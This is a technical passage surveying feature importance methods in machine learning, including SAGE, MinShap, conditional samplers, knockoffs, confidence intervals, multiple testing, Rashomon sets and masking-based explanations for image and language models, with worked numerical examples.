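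Strictly, the complete answer to question 2 includes X₄ as well as X₅, because X₄ contains noise that affects the target and that X₃ does not reveal. Ewald and colleagues give only X₅, the feature that leave-one-out and conditional importance singled out. If the noise in X₄ has a standard deviation of 0.1, the exact leave-one-out scores are 0.02 for X₄ and 2.01 for X₅. On a chart scaled to the largest score, 0.02 is easy to mistake for zero.

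### SAGE: averaging over every subset

Leave-one-out misses features that duplicate each other, and leave-one-in misses features that work only in combination, like the XOR coins. Covert and colleagues designed SAGE (Shapley additive global importance) to account for both kinds by considering every subset of features.

SAGE keeps one fitted model and hides features from it. When only the features in S are visible, the restricted model predicts the average of f over the hidden ones:

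f_S(x_S) = E[f(X) | X_S = x_S]

The value of the subset is the fall in risk compared with the average prediction, f_∅:

v(S) = E[L(Y, f_∅)] − E[L(Y, f_S(X_S))]

The SAGE value of Xⱼ is a weighted average of what it adds to each subset S of the other features:

SAGEⱼ = Σ_S w(S) × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!

The SAGE value of Xⱼ is the fall in risk when Xⱼ is revealed, averaged over every order of revealing the p features, as in the Shapley averaging described earlier. The weight w(S) is the share of orders in which exactly the features in S come before Xⱼ. The SAGE values of all the features add up to the model's total reduction in risk compared with always giving the average prediction. Permutation and leave-one-out scores generally do not add up to this total.

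Twenty features have over a million subsets, so analysts average over a random sample of feature orders. They also avoid retraining the model for each subset by averaging its predictions over the hidden features, given the values of the others. If the model is optimal under squared error or cross-entropy, this gives exactly the predictions that an optimal refit would make.

That equivalence holds only for *conditional* SAGE. *Marginal* SAGE fills in the hidden features independently of the visible ones. Suppose the target and the model both equal x₁, with variance 1, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁. Conditional SAGE gives each feature a score of ½, because either one alone determines the target. Marginal SAGE gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of 0, because the model doesn't use x₂.

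Covert and colleagues define SAGE with conditional draws but use marginal ones in their own experiments, because conditional draws are hard to produce for every subset. Marginal draws can create impossible rows, which they call undesirable. A published "SAGE value" may be either version, so the reader needs to know which one was used. In the salary example, conditional SAGE gives age a positive score because age alone predicts much of the salary, while marginal SAGE gives it zero.

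Covert and colleagues tested SAGE on five datasets. For each, they retrained models on thousands of random feature subsets and checked whether a subset's total score predicted the new model's performance. SAGE's correlations ranged from 0.49 on images of handwritten digits to 0.99 on bank marketing data. Leave-one-out did about as well on the bank and bike data, but its correlation was only 0.26 on credit data, −0.04 on breast cancer genes and −0.45 on the digits, where removing one pixel out of 784 makes almost no difference.

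This shows that leave-one-out scores are a poor guide to subsets far from the full set, which they aren't meant to describe. It is weaker evidence for choosing SAGE over alternatives that need less computation, because permutation importance came within about 0.003 of SAGE on every dataset and leave-one-in did better than SAGE on the breast cancer genes.

### A chain of three features

The average over subsets creates a problem of its own. Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, show it with a chain:

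X₁ → X₂ → X₃ → Y

Each variable after X₁ is the previous one plus independent noise of variance 1, and X₁ also has variance 1. The optimal model is f(x) = x₃, because the other two features add nothing once X₃ is known. The table shows how much each feature lowers the squared error when it is added, for each of the six possible orders.

| Order | X₁ adds | X₂ adds | X₃ adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₁, X₂, X₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
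| X₁, X₃, X₂ | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| X₂, X₁, X₃ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₂, X₃, X₁ | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| X₃, X₁, X₂ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| X₃, X₂, X₁ | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Average (conditional SAGE) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

X₁ gets its credit from the two orders in which it comes first. On its own it predicts part of the target, so it reduces the error by 1. In the other four orders, X₂ or X₃ comes before it and X₁ adds nothing.

The other measures give quite different scores for the same data and the same model:

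| Measure | X₁ | X₂ | X₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Conditional | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave-one-in | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Marginal SAGE | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Conditional SAGE | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |

An analyst who wants a small set of features could easily misuse the last row. If she keeps the two with the highest SAGE values, she includes X₂ although X₃ alone predicts equally well. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* makes the general point that the rules defining Shapley values do not make them suitable for selecting features, citing counterexamples by Fryer, Strümke and Nguyen. The SAGE value of X₁ is still informative to someone who may lose access to both X₂ and X₃.

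### What a non-zero SAGE value implies

Ewald and colleagues prove that, for an optimal model under squared error or cross-entropy, a non-zero conditional SAGE value implies that the feature is associated with the target given *some* subset of the other features. That subset may be empty, and it can't be identified from the score.

The SAGE values are positive for both X₁ in the chain and the XOR coins, even though the answers to questions 1 and 2 are reversed between the two cases, so a positive value settles neither question. X₁ has a positive value because it is informative when nothing else is known. Each coin is useless on its own, but under cross-entropy it has a value of ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35 because it is informative once the other coin is known.

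An analyst who computes SAGE can recover the missing information from the terms in the average. For an optimal model, v(G ∪ {j}) − v(G) equals the gain from adding feature j to the set G. She can answer question 3 without retraining by reporting this difference for the set she cares about.

Ewald and colleagues offer no rule linking marginal SAGE to associations. Its terms can be negative even for an optimal model. In the example with x₁ − x₂, revealing x₁ alone changes the prediction from 0 to x₁ and raises the risk from 1 to 2.

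### The minimum instead of the average

Zheng and Raskutti address the problem in the chain with a score they call MinShap, which takes the smallest number in each column of the table of orders instead of the average. X₁ and X₂ then score 0 and X₃ scores 1, the same as under leave-one-out.

It identifies redundant features correctly under *null monotonicity*, which means that a feature that adds nothing to some set also adds nothing to any larger set. Zheng and Raskutti derive this condition from two assumptions. The first is *faithfulness*, which means that every independence in the data follows from the causal structure, not from an exact cancellation. The second is that the target does not affect any of the features.

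The XOR coins violate the first assumption. Each coin adds nothing on its own, so its minimum is 0, although a model without it is wrong half the time. The second assumption fails in much of medicine, where symptoms and many biomarkers are effects of the disease. In the earlier collider example, X and Y are independent and Z = X + Y. Leaving out X raises the squared error by 0.5, but MinShap gives X a score of 0 because X alone adds nothing. An unmeasured cause that affects both Z and the target can produce the same pattern.

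When the condition does hold, the exact MinShap score is zero if and only if the leave-one-out score is zero, so any advantage of MinShap must come from estimation. Zheng and Raskutti simulated four kinds of target, 100 times each, with 20 features and 3,000 rows, and fitted boosted trees. Leave-one-out selected too many irrelevant features. Its selections also varied more from one dataset to another, with an average overlap between two selections of 0.67 to 0.74, compared with 0.78 to 0.98 for MinShap.

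Repeating leave-one-out on random halves of the data, and keeping only the features it selected at least 80% of the time, closed much of this gap. The overlap rose to between 0.72 and 1.00, though the procedure took much longer than MinShap. Combining many refits therefore seems to matter more than taking the minimum. The smallest of many noisy estimates also tends to be too low, so taking the minimum can drop a feature with a weak but real contribution.

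### Intervals for conditional Shapley importance

SAGE estimates vary with the sampled orders and with the data. Covert and colleagues computed intervals from the variation between orders, but Burk and colleagues left these out of their package as a method of inference because it is unclear how often such intervals contain the true value. (Intervals for refitting scores are further along, and the next section covers them.)

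*Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (Gnasso, 2026) gives confidence intervals, with a proof, for a measure closely related to conditional SAGE. The method splits the rows into folds. For each fold, it uses the remaining rows to learn how the features depend on each other, then draws values for the hidden features and computes a contribution for every row in the fold. The score is the mean of these contributions, and their spread gives the interval.

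The estimate needs a correction because it squares the difference between the full prediction and an average over a limited number of draws, and the random error in that average inflates the square. Gnasso splits the draws into two independent batches, computes the difference from each, and multiplies the two differences, so the random errors cancel on average.

In a simulation with 500 rows and five features, 95% intervals contained the true score in 91% to 96% of 100 repetitions, depending on the feature. That is about as close to 95% as 100 repetitions can show. But the features were independent, so conditional and marginal draws were equivalent. This made it easy to learn the dependence between features, which is otherwise the hard part of the conditional version.

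The score also differs from SAGE in that it measures how well a subset of features recovers the *model's prediction*, without using the target. Covert and colleagues show that the two coincide under squared error only if the model predicts the target's true conditional mean. For the overfitted model that predicts x for an unrelated target, x scores 1 on Gnasso's measure and −1 on SAGE.

### Two rankings of the bike rentals

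Ewald and colleagues use the daily bike rental data, which covers 731 days and 12 features, to show what an analyst may conclude when two measures disagree. A random forest with default settings reached an R² of 0.90 on test data. Permutation importance and leave-one-out, both computed with squared error, ranked the features differently.

The introduction and the later discussion give inconsistent accounts of the leave-one-out ranking. According to the introduction, the top six features on both measures include temperature, season, humidity and the number of days since data collection began. The later discussion lists the top six for leave-one-out as weather situation, season, temperature, month, wind speed and weekday, which omits humidity and the day count.

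We can conclude from the permutation ranking that this forest's accuracy depends most on those columns, but not that each of them is associated with rentals. Permutation scores support that second conclusion only under an independence condition, which these data violate. Temperature surely is associated with rentals, but a scatter plot is better evidence of that than its permutation score.

Ewald and colleagues conclude from the leave-one-out ranking that all six features in their later list are associated with rentals given the others. This is reasonable for weather situation, temperature and wind speed if the forest is close to optimal. It can't be right for season, month and weekday, because the day count determines the date and therefore all three. These columns add no information beyond the day count, so an optimal model would predict just as well without them.

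The forest does lose something, because it would need many splits on the day count to reconstruct a seven-day cycle. The linear learner that couldn't square X₁ had the same problem. The ranking therefore supports only the narrower claim that a random forest trained on this many days predicts better with these columns.

The next table lists what each score implies about the data. "Optimal" means optimal under squared error or cross-entropy in the third column, and under cross-entropy in the fourth. The rules come from Ewald and colleagues, except those for MinShap, which follow from Zheng and Raskutti's definition and theorem.

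| Measure | Association that a non-zero score implies | Assumptions | Assumptions for zero to imply no such association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | On its own | Feature independent of the others given the target | Optimal model; feature independent of the others, both overall and given the target |
| Leave-one-in | On its own | Optimal models | Optimal models |
| Conditional | Given all others | None | Optimal model |
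| Leave-one-out | Given all others | Optimal models | Optimal models |
| Relative, given G | Given G | Feature independent of the remaining features given G and the target | Optimal model; feature independent of the remaining features, both given G and given G and the target |
| Gain from adding to G | Given G | Optimal models | Optimal models |
| Conditional SAGE | Given some unknown subset | Optimal model | Optimal model |
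| MinShap | Given all others | Optimal models | Optimal models; null monotonicity |

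## Estimating the scores and their uncertainty

The rules in the last table hold for exact scores, but an analyst only has estimates. She computes the score from a limited number of rows, so an irrelevant feature can score above zero by chance. For conditional and relative importance, she also has to draw replacement values from a distribution she doesn't know. If she samples from the wrong distribution, more test rows won't correct the score.

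### Drawing from an unknown distribution

Suppose the analyst wants to redraw temperature in the bike rentals data given all the other features. Almost no two days match on all of those features, so every sampler relies on some assumption about how different days resemble each other.

A *Gaussian sampler* assumes that the features jointly follow a normal distribution. The conditional distribution of one feature is then also normal, with a mean that is a linear function of the others and a variance that is the same on every row. For two features with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.9, a row with x₂ = 2 gets a new x₁ from a normal distribution with mean 1.8 and variance 0.19. Burk and colleagues describe this sampler as fast but limited to continuous features. Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025), in *Conditional Feature Importance revisited*, warn that it often performs poorly in practice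 because the covariances are hard to estimate. It did very well in one of their simulations, where the features were normal.

Molnar, König and colleagues (2023) use a decision tree to divide the rows into subgroups, then shuffle the feature within each subgroup. They assume that the feature is unrelated to the other features within a subgroup. Strobl and colleagues' original method formed the subgroups from the cut points of the prediction forest, whereas a separate tree works with any prediction model. Blesch and colleagues point out that each subgroup needs enough rows and the analyst must find new subgroups for every conditioning set. In their modified version of the salary simulation, the subgroups did not properly correct a random forest's permutation scores.

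Chamma, Engemann and Thirion (2023), in *Statistically Valid Variable Importance Assessment through Conditional Permutations*, split the feature into a predictable part and a remainder:

1. Train a model, such as a random forest, to predict the feature from the other features.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value on each row. This leaves the residual.
3. Shuffle the residuals among the rows and add them back to the predictions.

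Suppose the forest predicts 4 degrees for a January day and 22 for a July day, and the actual temperatures are 6 and 21. The residuals are 2 and −1. If the two days swap residuals, January gets 3 degrees and July gets 24, which are both plausible.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues prove that with enough data this procedure draws from the correct distribution, provided that the residual is independent of the other features. Normally distributed features meet this condition. Temperature doesn't if it varies more in spring than in summer, and neither does a yes-or-no feature. For example, if the forest predicts 0.7 for a row whose value is 1 and 0.1 for a row whose value is 0, swapping their residuals produces 0.6 and 0.4, neither of which the feature can take. For such features, *Semi-knockoffs* suggests estimating the probability of each category with a logistic regression instead.

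*Knockoffs* are synthetic copies of all the features at once. Swapping any of the features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of originals and copies unchanged. This condition is stricter than conditional importance requires, and the extra strictness makes good knockoffs hard to produce. Blesch and colleagues add that results from a single set of knockoffs can be unstable.

Their own sampler is an *adversarial random forest*, which learns the joint distribution as follows:

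1. Shuffle every column separately to make a fake dataset, and train a random forest to tell real rows from fake ones. Its splits pick up the dependencies between features, since the fake rows lack them.
2. If the forest is right more than half the time, make new fake rows by drawing each feature separately within the leaves, and train another forest.
3. Stop when a forest can no longer tell the difference. The features are then roughly independent within each leaf.
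4. Estimate the distribution of each feature within each leaf.

To redraw temperature on a humid winter day, the sampler picks a leaf at random, with higher probability for leaves where such days are common, and draws a temperature from that leaf.

Blesch and colleagues tested this on 10,000 simulated datasets with 1,000 rows and ten features each. With at least 20 rows per leaf, a test at the 5% level flagged an irrelevant feature in 5% of the datasets, as it should. Smaller leaves lowered both the false positive rate and the *power*, the chance of detecting a relevant feature, because the new values stayed too close to the old ones. Larger leaves lost some of the dependence between features and raised the false positive rate slightly above 5%.

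They also compared samplers on data with two normal features and two categorical ones. Knockoffs that treat the categories as normally distributed numbers found the relevant categorical feature only in very large samples. Knockoffs that model one feature after another did about as well as the adversarial forest. Averaging over 20 draws per row instead of one helped both methods, but took much longer with knockoffs.

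### Why shuffling fails as a test

Chamma and colleagues measured how often irrelevant features look significant. They simulated 300 rows with 100 features in ten blocks, and raised the correlation within blocks from 0 to 0.8. They trained neural networks and tested each feature at the 5% level. The false positive rate rose above 5% with plain shuffling as the correlation increased, but stayed at 5% with shuffled residuals. The two methods ranked the features about equally well, so the choice between them matters mainly for deciding which features to report.

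More test rows make the problem worse. In the earlier example with two features correlated at 0.9, the forest behaved roughly like 1.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + x₃, although x₂ has no effect of its own. Shuffling x₂ in this model gives it a score of 0.45. As the test set grows, the score stays at 0.45 while its standard error shrinks towards zero, so x₂ eventually becomes significant at any level.

In a larger comparison with 1,000 rows, 50 features and five kinds of target, leave-one-out refitting, a knockoff test and the residual method all controlled the false positive rate. Strobl and colleagues' forest method did so less consistently. However, refitting and the knockoff test had little power. The residual method had high power when the prediction model was a neural network, but little when it was a random forest.

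| Sampler | Main assumption | Cost | Measured false positives at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | Features are jointly normal | Low | Under control for normal features, with a corrected test (Reyero Lobo and colleagues) |
| Tree subgroups | Feature is unrelated to the others within a subgroup | New subgroups for each feature and set | Inconsistent for the original forest version (Chamma and colleagues) |
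| Shuffled residuals | Residual is independent of the other features | One regression per feature and set | About 5% (Chamma and colleagues) |
| Knockoffs | Copies can be swapped with originals | High for repeated draws | Under control, but low power (Chamma and colleagues) |
| Adversarial random forest | Features are independent within leaves | Several forests, reusable for any set | 5% with leaves of 20 rows (Blesch and colleagues) |

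Chamma and colleagues also predicted the age of 8,357 volunteers in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, from brain scans and social variables. Of the 66 brain measurements that were significant under shuffling, 16 were not significant under the conditional test. Some of these 16 may be false positives of shuffling. Others may carry real information about age but nearly duplicate other measurements, and a conditional test would exclude those too.

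### When the errors of model and sampler multiply

Conditional tests often have the right false positive rate even though no sampler is exact. Reyero Lobo and colleagues attribute this to double robustness, which means that a good model protects against a poor sampler when the feature is irrelevant.

A linear model shows why. Suppose Xⱼ adds nothing about the target once the other features are known, but the fitted model gives it a small coefficient b. With an exact draw, the prediction has an error e, and the expected score is zero. Now suppose the sampler's draw is off by an amount d. The prediction moves by b × d, and the squared error becomes

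(e − bd)² = e² − 2bde + b²d²

The expected score is therefore b²E[d²] − 2bE[de], which is zero if the model ignores the feature (b = 0) or the sampler is exact (d = 0).

If neither is perfect, the errors multiply. Reyero Lobo and colleagues consider linear regression with normal features, with the model and the sampler trained on separate rows. The sampler is as likely to be too high as too low, so the term with de then averages out, leaving b²E[d²]. With n training rows, b and d are both typically around 1/√n, so the bias is around 1/n², or about 0.0001 for 100 rows.

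Leave-one-out refitting lacks this protection. Estimating p coefficients from n rows adds about σ²p/n to the risk, where σ² is the noise variance. Dropping an irrelevant feature removes one coefficient, which lowers the risk by about σ²/n. With a noise variance of 1 and 100 rows, the irrelevant feature scores about −0.01 on average, a hundred times the bias of the conditional score.

Double robustness also explains when plain shuffling works. Shuffling is a very bad sampler because it ignores the other features, so its accuracy depends on the model alone. In one simulation by Reyero Lobo and colleagues, shuffling gave irrelevant features scores near zero because a strong combination of learners had learned to ignore them. Chamma and colleagues' neural networks, trained on as few as 300 rows, evidently had not learned to ignore irrelevant features.

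*Semi-knockoffs* extends the result from linear regression to smooth models. For an irrelevant feature, the error in the loss is at most on the order of the model's slope in that feature times the sampler's error. In its experiments, the errors also shrank faster for random forests, which aren't smooth.

None of this protects the scores of relevant features. The model *should* have a slope in those features, so any error in the sampler passes into their scores. In the section on relative importance, for example, the adversarial forest gave an estimate of 0.4 when the exact score was 0.18. A conditional score can therefore reliably show that a feature matters but poorly measure how much.

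### One model, a learning algorithm or the population

An interval also has to match its target, and Burk and colleagues distinguish three. The simplest is a fixed model, because only the choice of test rows is random. For each held-out row, the analyst subtracts the loss with the original value from the loss with the new value. The score is the mean of these differences, and its standard error is their standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of rows. If 900 rows have a mean difference of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 3, the standard error is 0.1 and the 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.50.

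The *conditional predictive impact* (CPI) test in *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) uses these differences, with knockoffs as the replacement values. The analyst applies either a one-sided paired t-test or Fisher's exact test, which compares the observed mean with the means after randomly flipping the signs of the differences. The test works with any learner and any valid knockoff sampler. Blesch and colleagues run the same tests with their adversarial forest. Chamma and colleagues use "CPI" for conditional permutation importance, so the abbreviation's meaning depends on the paper.

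These tests, like the scores, need held-out rows, because an overfitted model can make noise look important on its training rows. With little data, Ewald and colleagues recommend cross-validation or the bootstrap, which let the analyst train and test repeatedly on different parts of the dataset.

That also gives her several models, which she needs if her target is the learning algorithm. A researcher who reports that "random forests rely on temperature here" has to allow for the fact that another training sample would have produced another forest. She can train on k random subsamples, compute the score on the remaining rows each time, and average the results. However, the usual variance of an average, s²/k, is too small because the subsamples overlap. Nadeau and Bengio's correction replaces it with

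(1/k + n_test/n_train) × s²

where s² is the variance of the k scores, and n_test and n_train are the numbers of rows for testing and training. Burk and colleagues cite a recommendation of 25 subsamples with 90% of the rows for training. The bracket is then 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15 instead of 0.04, which makes the interval almost twice as wide. Without the correction, the analyst could shrink the interval as far as she liked by repeating the procedure on the same data.

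*Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (2025) notes that the correction improves the variance estimate even though it relies on strong assumptions that often fail. The interval uses a t-distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. Burk and colleagues' package also offers it for refitting scores, though they know of no study of how well it works for those scores.

The most ambitious goal is to estimate the score that the optimal model would have in the population, which requires a learner close to that model and an interval. For scores computed by refitting, Williamson and colleagues derived intervals that use cross-validation. Reyero Lobo and colleagues estimate the same score without refitting. They redraw the feature k times on each row, average the model's k predictions, and compute the loss of that average. With many draws, the average approaches the prediction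 of an optimal model that doesn't use the feature.

With k draws, the score under squared error is too high by a factor of 1 + 1/k, and dividing by this factor corrects it. The factor is 1.01 for a hundred draws and 2 for a single draw, which is the ratio between conditional and leave-one-out scores from the previous section. More draws give more precise scores for relevant features, but a single draw keeps the double robustness that helps to reject irrelevant ones.

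Wang, Zhou and Hooker (2024), in *Targeted Learning for Variable Importance*, estimate the conditional score itself and repeatedly adjust the estimated distribution until the main bias disappears. They report that this is more accurate in small samples than a one-step correction. They also repeat an earlier claim that conditional and leave-one-out scores have the same population value, overlooking the factor of 2 between them.

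### Tests at exactly zero

Intervals for population scores become unreliable when the true importance is zero, which is the case where scientists need them most. As the training data grow, a good model stops responding to an irrelevant feature. The differences in loss then shrink towards zero on every row, so their mean and standard deviation both approach zero, and the ratio of the two need not follow a normal distribution. Reyero Lobo and colleagues raise this objection to the p-values of Chamma and colleagues. The false positive rates measured in simulations were still close to 5%, possibly because the models continued to respond a little to every feature.

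Williamson and colleagues avoid the problem for refitting scores by evaluating the full and the reduced model on different rows, so that the difference keeps some variance. This loses precision, and in Reyero Lobo and colleagues' simulations the method had little power and needed large samples to control false positives. Verdinelli and Wasserman instead widen the interval by an amount proportional to 1/√n. This is safe but very cautious, and on data from breast cancer patients, tests with a widened interval made no discoveries.

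A Wilcoxon test did better. It ranks the differences in loss by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. If the feature is irrelevant and the sampler is exact, original and redrawn values are interchangeable, so each difference is equally likely to be positive or negative, however small it is. With an estimated sampler, the false positive rate exceeds the chosen level by at most the *total variation distance* between the estimated and true distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any event. On the breast cancer data, the test found relevant features and kept errors under control for an artificial irrelevant feature that Reyero Lobo and colleagues had added as a check.

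### Testing without held-out rows

Setting rows aside reduces power in small samples. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) avoids this by comparing two replacements for the feature's value on each row it tests, without ever using the original value. One replacement comes from a regression of the feature on the other features, and the other from a regression on the other features *and the target*, each with a shuffled residual added.

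If the feature is irrelevant, the target adds no information about it, so both replacements follow the same distribution and neither has a systematically lower loss. If the feature is relevant, knowing the target brings the replacement closer to the feature's true value, which tends to lower its loss. A Wilcoxon test on the two losses detects this difference. Since neither replacement is the value that the model may have memorised, the analyst can use all the rows for both training and testing.

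In simulations with 300 rows and 50 features, this test was clearly more powerful than a comparable test that needs held-out rows. Its exact guarantee assumes that the analyst knows both regressions. When the regressions are estimated, the paper proves that the two distributions of losses approach each other as the data grow. It also conjectures, based on double robustness, that the signs of the differences are correct. The simulations support this conjecture, but there is no strict guarantee yet for estimated regressions.

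### Testing while data arrive

If a researcher gets a p-value of 0.06, then collects more data and tests again, the false positive rate of an ordinary test rises. *Sequential Conditional Independence Testing with Machine Learning Models* (Reyero-Lobo, Meziu and colleagues, 2026) builds on a method that allows repeated testing by treating the test as a series of bets.

The researcher starts with a capital of 1 and bets, on each new row, that the model will predict better with the real value than with a redrawn one. For a loss between 0 and 1, she multiplies her capital by

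1 + λ × (loss with the redrawn value − loss with the real value)

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If λ is 0.5 and the real value lowers the loss from 0.6 to 0.2, the capital grows by a factor of 1.2. For an irrelevant feature and an exact sampler, the bet is fair, so the expected capital stays at 1. The chance that it *ever* reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20. She can therefore stop and report a discovery at the 5% level as soon as it does.

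An inexact sampler makes the bet slightly unfair. If a is the sampler's error on a given row and b is the extent to which the model still depends on the irrelevant feature, then by double robustness the expected growth factor is at most 1 + λab. The false positive rate is therefore at most 5% times exp(λ × the sum of ab over all rows), as long as the assumed limits on a and b hold. If λ times the sum is 0.1, the bound rises from 5% to about 5.5%. Earlier bounds depended only on the sampler's error and were much looser.

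In practice the method also sets λ from past winnings. An irrelevant feature produces no winnings on average, so the bets shrink as well. Reyero-Lobo and colleagues call this triple robustness. They tested the method on three HIV mutations with different effects on drug resistance. It made no false discovery for the mutation without an effect, and most versions of the bet shown above detected the mutation with a small effect.

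### Testing many features

Testing 100 irrelevant features at the 5% level produces about five false discoveries on average. Burk and colleagues describe two ways to limit these errors. Controlling the *family-wise error rate* limits the chance of making even one false discovery, which suits confirmatory studies. Controlling the *false discovery rate* limits the expected share of reported features that are false discoveries, which is often enough for exploratory work.

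Suppose five features have p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.035 and 0.30. All but the last are below 0.05. Holm's method, which controls the family-wise error rate, compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, stopping at the first failure. It selects two features. The Benjamini–Hochberg method, which controls the false discovery rate, compares the p-values in the same order with 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. It selects the feature with the largest p-value that passes and all those with smaller p-values, four in total. This method can fail to control the false discovery rate under some kinds of dependence between the tests. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version works under any dependence, but selects only one feature here.

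*Semi-knockoffs* can also control the false discovery rate without p-values. It gives each feature a statistic that is equally likely to be positive or negative if the feature is irrelevant, so one can estimate how many of the strongly positive statistics are false discoveries by counting the strongly negative ones. If 20 features have statistics above a cut-off and one has a statistic below the negative of that cut-off, the estimated share of false discoveries is (1 + 1)/20, or 10%.

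### What a zero score leaves open

An estimate may be near zero only because there were too few rows. An interval from −0.01 to 0.02 rules out a large contribution, but one from −1 to 2 does not. A feature can be associated with the target even if its score is exactly zero.

The loss may not measure a feature's effect, as with the feature in the first section that affects only the target's spread. Suppose the target follows a normal distribution whose mean is x₂ and whose standard deviation is x₁, which is either 1 or 3 with equal probability, independently of x₂. Then x₁ scores zero under squared error. Now let the model predict the whole distribution, and let the loss be minus the logarithm of the probability density it gave to the actual outcome. Redrawing x₁ then gives the model the wrong spread half the time, and the score rises to 8/9 ≈ 0.89. Only the second loss would show the value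 of a blood test that reveals which patients have unpredictable outcomes.

A weak model misses more effects. In one of Blesch and colleagues' simulations, the target depended on whether each feature was in the middle half of its range or in the outer halves. A straight line can't represent this, since the effect is the same at both ends. Neural networks, random forests and support vector machines detected the strong effects every time, but the linear model did not.

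Better models and losses can't remove the problem completely. *Conditional independence testing* (2019) cites a proof by Shah and Peters that no test of conditional independence has power against every kind of dependence. Their theorem is stronger than that. For continuous variables, a test that keeps its false positive rate at 5% for *all* distributions has at most a 5% chance of detecting any particular dependence.

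To see why, suppose a biomarker is associated with a disease given the patient's temperature. In a second population, the data look the same, except that the distant decimal places of the temperature encode the biomarker's value. There the biomarker adds no information about the disease beyond the temperature, so a test should not flag it. But no realistic sample can distinguish the two populations, so a test that is right about one will be wrong about the other.

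Useful tests therefore have to rule out some distributions in advance. The samplers do this by assuming normally distributed features, independent residuals or simple relations between the features. An analyst can justify the p-value only if at least one such assumption is defensible for her data.

### The range over equally good models

These methods still don't account for the choice of model, which can change a permutation score a great deal, as the example with the duplicated feature showed. Fisher and colleagues therefore consider all the models of a given type, such as decision trees, whose risk is below a chosen threshold. They compute a feature's score in each model and report the lowest and highest. Such a collection of equally good models is called a *Rashomon set*.

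Suppose the target equals x₁, and the features x₁ and x₂ have variance 1 and correlation 0.9. If we accept any model of the form (1 − t)x₁ + tx₂ whose risk is at most 0.01, which means an R² of at least 0.99, then t can lie between about −0.22 and 0.22. The exact scores vary as follows.

| Score | Best model (t = 0) | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁, shuffled | 2 | 1.24 | 2.94 |
| x₁, redrawn given x₂ | 0.38 | 0.30 | 0.46 |
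| x₂, shuffled | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |
| x₂, redrawn given x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every acceptable model relies on x₁, so a hospital that uses any of them has to keep measuring it. But the permutation score of x₁ can more than double from one model to another. The conditional score of x₂ is zero in all of them because x₂ adds nothing beyond x₁.

Ewald and colleagues describe several extensions. The *variable importance cloud* plots the scores of all the good models to show whether one feature's score rises as another's falls. ShapleyVIC does the same for SAGE values and adds intervals. The *Rashomon importance distribution* shows how a feature's scores are distributed across the good models, with confidence intervals.

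A range over good models is not a confidence interval. It doesn't have to shrink as more data are collected, and it never will if two features are exact copies. It also depends on the type of model and the threshold for counting a model as good. If the analyst only considers linear models, a feature with a purely U-shaped effect can score zero in all of them.

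## Removing pixels, words and internal units of neural networks

An image classifier needs a value for every pixel, just as the bike rentals model needs a temperature for every day. To measure how much a prediction depends on one patch of a photo, an analyst therefore has to choose something to replace the patch with. She has to make the same choice for a word in a sentence, or for a unit inside the network whose output feeds into later units.

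*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods as combinations of three choices: how to remove a feature, which behaviour of the model to measure, and how to summarise the results. Permutation importance shuffles the feature, measures the loss over a dataset, and removes one feature at a time. Occlusion, an early method for images, sets a patch to zero and measures the change in a single prediction. The choices are independent, so an analyst could combine one method's shuffling with another's summary.

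Most ways of removing a patch or a word are either marginal or conditional.

| Replacement | In an image | In a sentence | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed value | Black or grey patch | Mask token, or a vector of zeros | Marginal |
| Average | Average colour | Average word vector | Marginal |
| Value from another input | Same patch from another photo | Word from another sentence | Marginal |
| Value from a generative model | Patch painted in to match its surroundings | Word that fits the rest of the sentence | Conditional |

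Replacing a feature with a fixed value counts as marginal because the value doesn't depend on the rest of the input. Blurring is neither marginal nor conditional, since the new patch still depends on the old one. Covert and colleagues point out that a large object such as a mountain remains visible after blurring, so this method doesn't fully remove the information.

Replacing part of a photo with black and filling it in with a generative model can both give misleading scores. In a photo taken at night, a dark patch of sky scores zero if the analyst replaces it with black, even if the darkness led the network to answer "night". In a daytime photo, the black square is out of place and may itself change the prediction. A generative model avoids this problem, but if it replaces a dog's ear with another dog's ear, the ear scores about zero. That score is correct as a measure of what the ear adds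 to the rest of the photo, but misleading about whether the network uses the ear.

Covert and colleagues argue that averaging the predictions over the conditional distribution is the only approach consistent with the axioms of probability. This is a good argument for questions about information, but it doesn't settle questions about the network itself, for the reasons Janzing and colleagues gave for tabular data.

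### Masked words

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) studied BERT and RoBERTa in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*. Both language models first learn to fill in masked words, and developers then train them further on complete sentences for a particular task.

Suppose a model classifies single words as positive or negative, and an analyst removes each word by replacing it with the mask token. Every word's score then depends on the model's prediction for a lone mask token, which never appeared in the task's training data. If the model gives "great" a 95% chance of being positive and the mask token 50%, "great" scores 0.45. If another training run gives the mask token 90% and "great" the same 95%, "great" scores 0.05. Hase and colleagues object that people expect a score to reflect what the model has learned from data, but this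 score partly reflects the model's random starting weights.

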